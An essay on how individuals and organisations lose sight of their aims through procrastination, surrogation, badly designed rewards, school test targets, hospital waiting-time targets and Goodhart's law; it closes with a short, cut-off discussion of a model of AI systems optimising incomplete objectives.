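People can also put off a task they know is important. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) describes an economic model in which this happens for two reasons. First, the person is biased toward the present, and multiplies all effort and rewards after today by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.6, ten units of effort tomorrow feel like six today. Second, the person naively believes that this bias will be gone by tomorrow.

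In a simple case, a task takes effort c and brings a total benefit B, and each day of delay loses an amount d. The naive person expects to do the task tomorrow if they don't do it today, and so compares two values:

Doing it today = −c + βB

Doing it tomorrow = β(−c + B − d)

The person acts today only if the first value is at least as large as the second. Because βB appears in both, it cancels out, which leaves

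c ≤ βd / (1 − β)

The decision depends only on the effort, the loss from one day's delay, and the strength of the bias, not on the task's total worth.

Suppose the founder has a β of 0.6, and her important task takes 10 units of effort, is worth 1,000, and loses 4 units of value for each day she waits. Under the rule, she acts only if the effort is at most 0.6 × 4 / 0.4 = 6, so she waits. Doing the task today feels worth −10 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 590, while doing it tomorrow feels worth 0.6 × (−10 + 996) = 591.6. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. If the task were worth a million, the two values would be 599,990 and 599,991.6, and tomorrow would still look better by 1.6.

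One of her small tasks might take 2 units of effort, be worth 20, and lose 2 for each day she delays. She would accept up to 3 units of effort for it, so she does it immediately. The important task is worth fifty times as much, but she leaves it undone.

This calculation holds the loss from delay constant while the total benefit changes, which is realistic for some large projects, where one more day hardly seems to matter. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's full model, a completed task yields the same benefit in every later period, so delaying a more valuable task loses more. Even then, higher stakes can make procrastination worse.

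O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a naive person who can do only one of two tasks. The small task takes no effort and the large one takes 40 units. β is again 0.6, and the person also applies ordinary discounting of 20% per period.

| Benefit per period from the small task | Benefit per period from the large task | What the person plans to do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 | The small task | The small task, at once |
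| 22 | 40 | The large task | Nothing |
| 44 | 80 | The large task | The large task, at once |

If the benefits double, the large task becomes the better choice, because doing it now is worth 56 to the person and doing the small one is worth 52.8. But doing the large task next period seems to be worth 57.6, so the person keeps putting it off. They also skip the small task, which would have been worth doing, because they plan to do the large one. If the benefits double again, the person would lose too much by waiting, so they do the large task.

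They give saving for retirement as an example. A person has $10,000 in an account that pays 1% interest and could easily move it to one that pays 6%. Instead, the person plans to search for an account that pays 6.2%, and may put off the search for years. Over 30 years the money would grow to about $13,500 at 1%, $57,400 at 6% and $60,800 at 6.2%. The person risks losing most of the gain to get an extra $3,400.

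People who fully understand their own present bias may wait a short while, but they eventually act because they can see that otherwise they never will. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any underestimate of the bias, however slight, can cause endless delay for some possible set of tasks. They don't think people actually delay forever, since deadlines arrive and people learn about themselves, but they suspect that this learning is slow and doesn't carry over well from one situation to another.

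The model explains the list the founder gave her friend, because a procrastinator of this kind can always name the important task and sincerely intends to start it tomorrow. But it doesn't explain her excitement about the small tasks, since someone who was only postponing the important work would have no reason to think the small tasks were a good substitute for it.

### Answering an easier question

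When people have to judge something difficult, they may instead judge something related and easier that comes to mind, without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. For example, people asked how happy they are with their lives may answer according to their mood at that moment.

Rationalist writers have extended this idea from judgments to goals. Instead of answering the hard question "How could I advance this cause?", a person may answer the easier one, "What do people who advance causes usually do?" The answers come immediately, for example that such people work all the time, speak for a political party, or write papers. Someone who acts on these answers will be busy with activities connected to the goal, and may never ask whether they are the best way to reach it. Salamon's comedian could have come to watch cartoons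 in this way, since cartoons are easy to associate with comedy.

The easier question is often a good guide to the harder one, which is presumably why people rely on it. For example, work that people associate with a goal tends to help with that goal at least a little.

Critics of the idea that people replace a hard question with a simpler one object that it can explain any wrong answer after the fact, because every wrong answer is the right answer to some other question. Defenders reply that the idea does predict that an instant answer to a hard question will usually be an answer to a simpler one. A stricter test would identify the simpler question in advance. Experiments on surrogation come close to this, because the researchers choose the measure that people might mistake for the goal.

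### When the measure replaces the goal

Suppose a manager whose job is to keep customers satisfied receives customer survey results. If the manager is prone to surrogation, they will choose whatever raises the survey score, even when it leaves customers worse off.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term and tested how pay affects the mistake. In two experiments, the tendency to make it was strongest when pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and weaker when pay depended on several. They predicted this from Kahneman and Frederick's theory. A single measure is easy to confuse with the strategy, while several measures that don't always agree remind people that each one captures only part of it.

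Participants continued to favour the measure after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when favouring it cost them money, so money alone doesn't explain their choices. They seem to have become confused about what they were trying to achieve. A manager who chases a score only for the money is acting rationally under a foolish pay scheme, as were the software testers who generated easy bugs for a bonus.

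The experimental study *Surrogation* found that showing managers a measure was enough to make them treat it as the goal, even with no pay attached. It also found support for the theory that keeping the measure and the goal apart takes more mental effort than confusing them. This matters for the founder because nobody paid her by the task. If people can mistake a number they are simply shown for the goal, they may do the same with one they made up.

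Pay seems to make the problem worse, and the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley has found one reason. When a bonus depends on a measure, people first distort their decisions to raise it. They then come to believe that the measure affects the real goal more than they had thought, possibly because acting one way and believing another is uncomfortable. Someone can therefore start by knowingly gaming a score and end up believing in it. This may be a common route into drift, and it would be hard to detect because the person's explanation of their behaviour changes along with the behaviour.

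In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains as they read phrases describing either measures or strategic objectives. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words, such as "table", than to abstract words, such as "justice", also responded more to the measures than to the objectives. Regions that respond more to abstract words showed the opposite pattern.

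People who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity were less likely to surrogate (treat the measure as if it were the goal). This fits the idea that a measure comes to mind more easily than the goal behind it, and that effort can correct the mistake. But the result is only a correlation, and people who already understood the difference between the measure and the goal may have thought longer because they had more to think about.

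### Numbers count for more than words

Presenting information as a number can itself distort a decision. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 people, the largest body of evidence on why people prefer what is easy to count. Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their plan before they see the results, so they can't choose the analysis that happens to work.

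In a typical experiment, people choose between two options, each better in one respect. The researchers show one quality as a number and the other in words, symbols or a bar, and decide at random which quality gets the number. In one example, people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Some saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, while others saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs. The two groups had essentially the same information, but 52% chose the five-star hotel when the ratings were numbers, and only 33% did when the prices were.

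The table shows how often people chose a given option when the number described its strength, and when the number described its weakness.

| Choice | People | Option | Number describes its strength | Number describes its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Better rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
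| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire, with a bonus at stake | 1,000 | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity for a $1 gift, in person | 701 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity for a $1 gift, representative US sample | 602 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Charity for a $1,000 gift, social media users | 236 | Better finances, worse culture | 48.3% | 35.6% |

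The first six results were statistically significant. The last one, which came closest to everyday conditions, was not (p = 0.065). The researchers wanted 1,000 participants but recruited only 236 in the time they had set. The difference was about as large as in some of the earlier experiments, so the small sample could plausibly explain the lack of significance, but the result isn't yet a successful replication outside the laboratory.

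In another experiment, people gave more weight to a quality when it was the only one shown as a number. About 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. The first was more likely to advance in the firm, and the second was more likely to stay. When only the chance of advancement was a number, 44% chose the first engineer, and when only the chance of staying was a number, 22% did. When both qualities appeared as numbers, 28% chose the first engineer, and when both appeared in words, 33% did, which is not a significant difference. The instructions told participants which number each phrase stood for, so they didn't have to guess what "likely" meant.

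The effect can also cost people money. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for each trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than scores for judging angles. People who saw the angle scores as numbers relied on them too much and earned 6% less than the other group.

Chang and colleagues think the main cause is that numbers are easy to compare. They tested this by replacing simple scores with awkward ones, so that 75 out of 100 became 51 out of 68. The simple scores moved people 9 percentage points toward the option with the better number. The awkward scores moved them about 6 points the other way, so people seem to have relied less on a number when it was hard to use. People who said they were comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect, but actual numerical skill made no clear difference.

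In a supplementary experiment about restaurants, researchers asked people whether the cost of the meal or the travel time mattered more. About three-quarters said cost, regardless of which one was shown as a number. But in a separate experiment with the same restaurants, changing which one was shown as a number changed which restaurants people chose. Their priorities apparently stayed the same while their choices changed, so someone could describe their aim accurately and still act against it.

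Over a longer period, the priorities themselves may change. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, and develops the idea in his 2026 book *The Score*. A person with rich, hard-to-state values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and then starts using the simple version to decide what to do. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about the step count, or join Twitter to talk with people and end up writing for likes. Scores are attractive partly because, like points in a game, they make it clear what to do next and how well one is doing.

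Value capture goes further than surrogation. The surrogating manager still wants satisfied customers but is wrong about how to get them, so evidence about the customers could correct the mistake. A person whose values have been captured may look at the evidence and not care, because they are doing well by their new standard, like the shopper who is happy to open car doors all afternoon after taking the pill. Nguyen's argument rests on philosophical analysis and familiar examples, and the experiments described here are too short to test it.

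### Do people lose purposes they chose themselves?

None of these experiments involved people working alone on goals they had chosen themselves. The doctors worked for a hospital, and researchers set the goals in the laboratory experiments.

The experiments show that drift doesn't require a long chain of command. The people who took three chocolates instead of five had no boss who wanted urgent work, and the people who hired the wrong worker lost their own money. Yudkowsky's door-opener neglects the chocolate because someone else wants it, but these people neglected rewards they would have received themselves. Salamon therefore seems right that individuals are bad at choosing the most effective action, even when the better option is in front of them.

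But the effects are moderate. In the urgency experiment, most people still chose the larger reward, and showing a quality as a number typically changed the choices of 10 to 30 people in every hundred. Participants also had little reason to care about the goals. Choi and colleagues later found that managers who help to select a strategy are less likely to confuse it with its measure, which suggests that these results understate how well people hold on to purposes they chose themselves. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that people seldom lose track of plans they devised.

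The experiments on habits found that people usually stop a sub-task when they can see that the reason for it is gone. They are worse at noticing when an easy task has replaced an important one, or when a score has replaced the aim, because the easy task usually does some good and the score is usually connected to the aim. Individuals probably drift from their own goals in these two ways fairly often. Almost all of the experiments lasted a single sitting, so how far people drift over months or years is still unknown.

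## Why do organisations reward the measurable part of a job?

In the experiments on surrogation, people confused a score with an aim without much outside pressure. In an organisation, someone has usually chosen the score and tied people's money or careers to it. Yudkowsky's longest example in *Lost Purposes* is American schooling. He finds it amazing that any of the original purpose survives, given how many people stand between the parent who wants a child to learn and the child in the classroom.

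### From the politician to the child

The table follows his account down the chain. Each link loses some information about whether children are learning and some of the incentive to care.

| Link | Information lost | Incentive lost |
|---|---|---|
| Parents to politicians | Parents don't sit in the classes, so they judge politicians by whether they seem "tough on education" | Politicians need to look busy to voters this year, not in fifteen years when the children want jobs |
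| Politicians to officials | Politicians have no time to study the data, and see mainly that officials are busy and commissioning studies | Officials have to show progress, so they care only about progress they can measure this year |
| Officials to textbook committees | Committees compare books by how many subjects they cover, and the committees for different grades don't coordinate | Nobody who buys the book has to learn from it |
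| Committees to teachers | Teachers can see that the book is far too long, but they don't choose it | The teachers' own future isn't at stake, which limits how much unpaid effort they will spend on complaining |
| Teachers to children | Children know how dull the lessons are, but have no way to tell the people who planned them | Children can't pay, vote or sit on a committee |

This chain can produce bad schools even if nobody in it wants them. Textbook publishers, for example, would be happy to make good books. But they know the committees favour books that cover more subjects, so they cram in as many as possible. The class gets through less than a quarter of the book by the end of the year, and the next teacher starts again with another one.

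Yudkowsky's remedy is to "make the politicians go to school", which would give the people who set the rules both the missing information and a reason to care. His account rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence, and it assumes that most people in the chain look after their own position, although he concedes that people often want to do their jobs well. It also omits that mandatory tests were introduced partly to repair this chain. A test gives parents and officials some information about what children have learned, but the trouble comes from what the test doesn't measure.

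### When the rules become the aim

Officials can also lose sight of an aim by caring too much about the rules meant to serve it, as the sociologist Robert Merton explained in his 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large office needs its staff to apply the rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. The staff then become devoted to the rules instead of the aims, and apply the rules even in cases that their writers didn't foresee. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value."

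His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship in 1927, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went with an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag, to a base on land the United States had a claim to. The naturalisation bureau said it could not assume that the base was American soil. The residence rule presumably exists to ensure that applicants have real ties to the country, and Balchen had stronger ties than most.

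Unlike Yudkowsky's door-opener, the officials in this case weren't paid for each refusal. Merton thought promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension made officials timid, but he also stressed their pride in the established way of doing things. If he was right, removing a badly designed bonus won't always get people to pursue the original aim again.

Vague aims are probably the easiest to displace. Warner and Havens (1968) argued in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* that when an aim is intangible, nobody can tell whether the organisation is achieving it, and attention shifts to goals that keep the organisation going. For example, a charity that aims to "strengthen the community" can't easily tell whether it did so last year, but it can tell whether its membership and budget grew. By contrast, a charity that aims to vaccinate 5,000 children would notice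 if it had vaccinated only 300.

Public agencies have this problem more than most organisations. Bohte and Meier (2000) point out in *Goal displacement* that the final social results of an agency's work are hard to judge, so governments evaluate agencies by their outputs. Inspections, for example, are easier to count than the workplace discrimination they prevent.

But organisations can drift from concrete aims too. *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor People's Cooperative Farm* (Finney and McGranahan, 1972) describes a farm that a health centre set up in 1968 in one of the poorest counties of the Deep South. The centre's doctors had been prescribing food as medicine. The farm was meant to grow cheap or free vegetables for malnourished families and pay its members wages for part-time work. It began with fewer than 100 rented acres and a federal grant of $152,000, and its founders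 knew federal funding would last only about three years.

The founders hoped that local labour and volunteers would then keep it going, but they couldn't get enough of either in such a poor place. By 1972 the farm worked more than 500 acres and grew more and more of its crop for large commercial buyers. Nobody there had forgotten the hungry families, who still benefited substantially from the farm. It sold to distant buyers because it would otherwise have closed. The displacement was only partial, and commercial sales had been one of the original goals, so it is hard to say whether the sales had become the farm's purpose or were still a way to pay for helping the families.

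### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Managers also cause drift directly by rewarding something other than what they want. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975 and later updated (Kerr, 1995).

One insurance company wanted to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but usually not about overpayments, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

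The company's annual raises made things worse. The company hoped for good performance, but the raises mainly rewarded attendance, so it got good attendance instead. An outstanding worker got 5%, but each section could have only two of them. Almost everyone else got 4%, and a worker guilty of gross negligence got 3%. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. On a salary of $30,000, excellent work earned an extra $300 a year, while a third late arrival within six months cost most workers $1,200.

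Kerr's other examples vary in quality. In Broward County, Florida, courts paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. It is unclear how much the higher fee contributed, because Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same either way, and people may have started many of these cases only when the person was clearly incapacitated.

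Soldiers make a better comparison because their reward differed between two wars. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so he had a selfish reason to help win it. In Vietnam he went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever happened in the war. Kerr thinks this helps explain why disobedience was more common in Vietnam. He admits to oversimplifying, and the wars differed in many other ways.

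He suggests that managers make these mistakes largely because they want a simple, objective standard, and because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. A basketball player's points appear in the statistics, while a pass that lets someone else score is easier to overlook. Official aims also tend to be vague on purpose. Politicians who promise "health care for all", for example, have good reason not to say who will pay for it, because they would lose some of their support.

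### The multitask model

Kerr shows that rewards often go wrong, but a manager still has to decide when to offer one. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model of this decision. In its simplest form, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The employer sets the worker's pay as

pay = β + α × measured result

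where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. Earlier models usually assumed that nobody works without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume instead that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat salary, and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

Suppose a teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week preparing lessons and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school asks her to spend five hours on test drill and five on teaching curiosity. Neither does pupils much good without the other, so suppose the value to pupils is the hours spent on drill multiplied by the hours spent on curiosity. If she is paid a flat salary, she divides her time as asked, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

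The school now pays her a $20 bonus for each hour of drill reflected in test scores. Moving an hour from curiosity to drill earns her $20 for no extra effort, so she moves all five. She also works longer. If she would need at least $8 to work an eleventh hour, $16 for a twelfth and $24 for a thirteenth, she stops after twelve. Her pupils get twelve hours of drill instead of five and their scores rise, but with no time spent on curiosity, the value to them is 12 × 0 = 0.

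Most teachers aren't indifferent. Suppose another teacher would give up $50 to keep her first hour on curiosity, $40 to keep the second, and $30, $15 and $5 for the next three. For a $20 bonus, she moves only the last two to drill. If she also works the two extra hours, she spends nine hours on drill and three on curiosity, worth 9 × 3 = 27 to her pupils. The same bonus that ruined the indifferent teacher's lessons has slightly improved hers, although the school has to pay $180 a week for it.

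Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best bonus rate for a case where the worker always does some of both tasks:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes as effort rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r), because a bonus then makes the worker's income uncertain.

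If another hour of drill is worth 10 but displaces half an hour spent on curiosity, and curiosity is worth 20 an hour, the top of the fraction is 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. The school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures drill perfectly. If curiosity were worth more than 20 an hour, the formula would give a negative bonus, meaning the school would pay teachers more for lower scores.

Flat pay is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and the worker doesn't mind how they split their time between it and the rest. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure. They think it explains why home remodelling contracts rarely penalise lateness, although delays are common and can make a homeowner miserable. Commercial construction contracts often do penalise it, probably because commercial buyers can specify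 the quality they want and check that they got it.

The model also suggests dividing jobs differently. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, with a bonus, and another for everything that tests miss, on a flat salary. If the two kinds of teaching can be separated, the bonus would not draw effort away from teaching curiosity, because the teacher who can earn it would not have that task.

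Another possible answer is to measure more things. In earlier experiments, people paid on several measures were less prone to surrogation. But in the simulation study *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, performance stalled when an organisation imposed many weakly related measures, because its members could find almost no change that improved all of them.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure what each person sold. Where that was hard, firms tended to use employees, whom they can pay a salary. Holmström and Milgrom chose these correlations because they fit the model, so the correlations support it but don't really test it.

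Flat pay is often best in the model, but the employer there wants the whole job done and knows what each part is worth. In Yudkowsky's chain, the official who sets the teacher's target also has a target to meet, and rising test scores will meet it. Everyone who approved the teacher's bonus can therefore benefit from it even if it is bad for the children.

### Test scores in American schools

The United States tried this on a large scale with the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002. The act required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade, and schools that repeatedly missed their targets faced penalties.

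In 2011, the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated the effect of the No Child Left Behind Act by comparing states that had already held schools responsible for test results, where the law changed less, with states that had not. They used scores from a separate national test that carried no penalties, so schools had little reason to drill for it. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved somewhat, particularly among low-achieving groups, but fourth-grade reading scores did not.

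The maths gains are hard to dismiss as teaching to the test, but earlier results from Chicago were less encouraging. Jacob found that when the city attached consequences to its own test in the 1990s, scores on it rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried no consequences. Teachers spent less time on science and social studies, as the multitask model predicts. Schools also placed more pupils in special education. *Lost Purposes* mentions a survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80% of teachers in the first years of school spent less than an hour a week on science. Yudkowsky blames the federal law but gives no figure from before the law.

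Schools can also raise their average by choosing who takes the test. Randall Reback and Julie Cullen studied the incentives that Texas gave schools in the 1990s to exempt pupils from its exams, and found a moderate amount of strategic exemption. Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago by checking for suspicious patterns of answers, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

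*Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of Georgia elementary schools, found that blaming individual teachers doesn't explain large outbreaks of cheating well. Scandals there tended to arise when decisions about breaking the rules moved up to school and district leaders. In Georgia's best-known case, in Atlanta, state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Ethics Unwrapped's *Making the Grade*, a teaching page about the case, adds that people are more likely to game a target when it is unrealistic and the pressure to meet it is high. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a chain in which the leaders also need good numbers.

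The federal law seems to have improved younger children's maths, but also to have somewhat harmed teaching in subjects that schools weren't judged on. Critics worried about the law's effect on curiosity because there is no good measure of it, and for the same reason that effect is still unclear.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

The evidence from English hospitals is more favourable. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's results, and threatened to dismiss the managers of failing hospitals. The longest permitted wait for a planned operation fell in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months in 2005. Emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours.

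The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, according to the National Audit Office. For planned operations, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the same target regime. They found in 2010 that the targets had shortened waits, and they saw no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

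Hospitals also gamed the targets. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who reviewed the evidence in 2006, describe patients waiting in ambulances outside emergency departments until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours, because the wait was measured only from when they came in. Nine hospital trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. The worst case was probably the Bristol Eye Hospital. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost some of their vision over two years.

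Even so, the four-hour target may have saved lives. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that it shortened waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients and ordered more treatment, some of it perhaps only to meet the target, but the researchers think the shorter waits caused most of the fall in mortality.

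Patients dislike waiting and some are harmed by it, so cutting waits is useful even if a hospital does nothing else. Drilling for a test is worth much less by itself. That difference probably matters more than how hard either government pushed. The Bristol patients lost their sight because the target covered only one of the two kinds of appointment they needed.

### Was the purpose lost or hidden?

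In the examples so far, the stated aim has usually been the real one. Kerr doubted that this is always true, and listed hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems. In many American states, defence lawyers fund judges' election campaigns, while prosecutors are not allowed to contribute. He suggests that if the judges are then lenient, the people who paid for the campaigns may be getting what they wanted.

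Robin Hanson, who raised this objection to *Lost Purposes*, later wrote a book about it with Kevin Simler, *The Elephant in the Brain*. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), he discussed the book's thesis that in many areas of life people name one motive and act on another, usually a more selfish one. For example, people say they go to school to learn, but employers may value a degree mainly because it shows that a person was already clever and hard-working. If students want a degree for the same reason, they get what they want even if they forget everything after the exam.

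Yudkowsky describes such a student, who wants a high-paying job and studies 12th-century knitting patterns because the university requires it. He also says the politicians want to look as if they are doing something. So he and Hanson agree that many people in the system have private motives, and disagree mainly about whether the system as a whole was ever for learning.

A practice can serve a purpose that nobody has in mind, as Merton argued in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). His example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which brings a scattered people together although it doesn't produce rain. Muller concludes in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that an institution may survive because of such unintended effects, rather than because people believe in its declared aim. The dancers sincerely want rain, so they have neither lost sight of the ceremony's declared aim nor used it to disguise another.

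The most direct evidence for telling a lost purpose from a hidden one is a record of what the organisation used to do. Finney and McGranahan could show that the cooperative farm had drifted because they knew its original aims and could follow the changes over several years. If a practice never served its stated aim, a hidden purpose is more likely.

It also helps to look at cases where the stated benefit and the suspected one differ. The last year of high school or college probably teaches no more than the year before, but it ends with a diploma. American studies have generally found that finishing it raises earnings by more than an ordinary year does, which suggests that employers pay partly for the certificate. This isn't conclusive, because people who finish may differ from those who drop out in ways that employers would notice without the diploma.

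An account of an institution's hidden purpose should also explain the details. Hanson once suggested that school prepares people to submit to the demands of modern workplaces. A critic replied on Econlib (2016) that this might be plausible for college but was outlandish for younger pupils. Younger pupils have one teacher for most of the day and do simple exercises with clear instructions, and their schools try to keep weak pupils' results private. This doesn't look like practice for a job with several bosses, ambiguous tasks and public rankings.

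How people react when they could easily find out whether they are meeting their aim often shows whether they have just lost sight of it. The founder readily admitted, when her friend asked, that she had been choosing easy tasks. Kerr describes personnel managers who persuade their firm to buy an expensive training programme and then collect enthusiastic anecdotes about it, but don't want a formal evaluation. If they had merely lost sight of whether the programme worked, they would have little reason to avoid finding out.

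The answer affects what a reformer should do. If a school board has stopped thinking about curiosity, reminding it may be enough. But if parents mainly want grades that will get their children into a good college, they will fight a school that stops preparing for the tests, even if their children learn more.

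## When is a measure or sub-task a safe stand-in for the aim?

Large aims require sub-tasks, and most organisations also need measures. Some of these serve the aim well. Shorter waits in English emergency departments probably saved lives. But a waiting-time target at the Bristol Eye Hospital caused some patients to lose part of their vision. Economists, AI researchers and medical statisticians have tried to predict which stand-ins will still serve the aim once people work toward them.

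### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about measures comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a bounty on rats in French-colonial Hanoi. Officials paid for each tail as evidence of a dead rat, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

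Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from its goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height could run into all of them:

- Regressional: the measure reflects the goal imperfectly, so the highest scorer owes part of the score to something else. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
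- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A coach who puts the team in high heels makes them taller but no better at basketball.
- Adversarial: other people have their own goals and manipulate the measure. Candidates who know that the coach wants tall players can lie about their height.

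The variants need different remedies. A tape measure would catch the liars, but it wouldn't make the tallest candidate the best player.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection is fair, because in the simplest regressional case the relationship between the measure and the aim doesn't break down.

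### Choosing the option with the highest score

In that case, each option's score is its true value plus a random error. Suppose the founder scores some possible projects. Their true values have a standard deviation of 10, and so do the errors in her scores, which are unrelated to the true values. A project with a high score is then probably better than average, but she has probably also overrated it. If both quantities follow a bell curve,

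expected true advantage = score advantage × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Here both are 100, so the fraction is one half. A project that scores 20 points above average is really only 10 points better, on average.

The table shows what she gets by choosing the top scorer as the list gets longer, in points above the average project. In the last column, one score in 1,000 also contains a typo that adds 1,000 points.

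| Projects compared | Winner's score, without typing mistakes | Winner's true value, without typing mistakes | Winner's true value, with typing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 10 |

Without the typing mistakes, the winner is always about half as good as it looks, but a longer search still finds a better project. The founder should therefore pick the top scorer but expect it to fall short of its score. A second score with independent errors would give her a fair estimate of the winner's quality. Economists judged No Child Left Behind this way, using a separate national test, and hidden tests can check AI agents in the same way.

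*Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. The correction changes an agent's choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose an ambitious project scores 20 with the usual error of 10, and a small one scores 15 with an error of only 5. The ambitious project has an expected advantage of 20 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 10, and the small one has 15 × 100 / (100 + 25) = 12, so the agent should choose the small one. Some preference for what is easy to measure is therefore rational, which makes it harder to tell when the preference has gone too far.

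The typing mistakes are rare but huge, so they matter more when the founder looks at more projects. With 10 projects, she will almost certainly not meet one. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one score contains one. The winner is then usually not much better than average, and she would have done better to look at only 100.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more generally that how badly a measure fails depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If such gaps are likely enough, pushing the measure too far can stop helping the goal (the "weak" law) or harm it (the "strong" law). A measure that has worked well for choosing among a few options can therefore fail when an organisation or a computer uses it to search through many more.

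### When the measure leaves something out

A measure can also omit something that matters. Whoever pursues the measure then has no reason to preserve what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a model in which a person gives a robot an objective. They assume that:

- The person values several features of the world, and more of each is always better.
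- Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another.
- The robot's objective covers only some of the features, and rises with each of those.
- The robot raises its objective as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. They leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement.

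Suppose the site starts with little revenue and engagement and plenty of the rest.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
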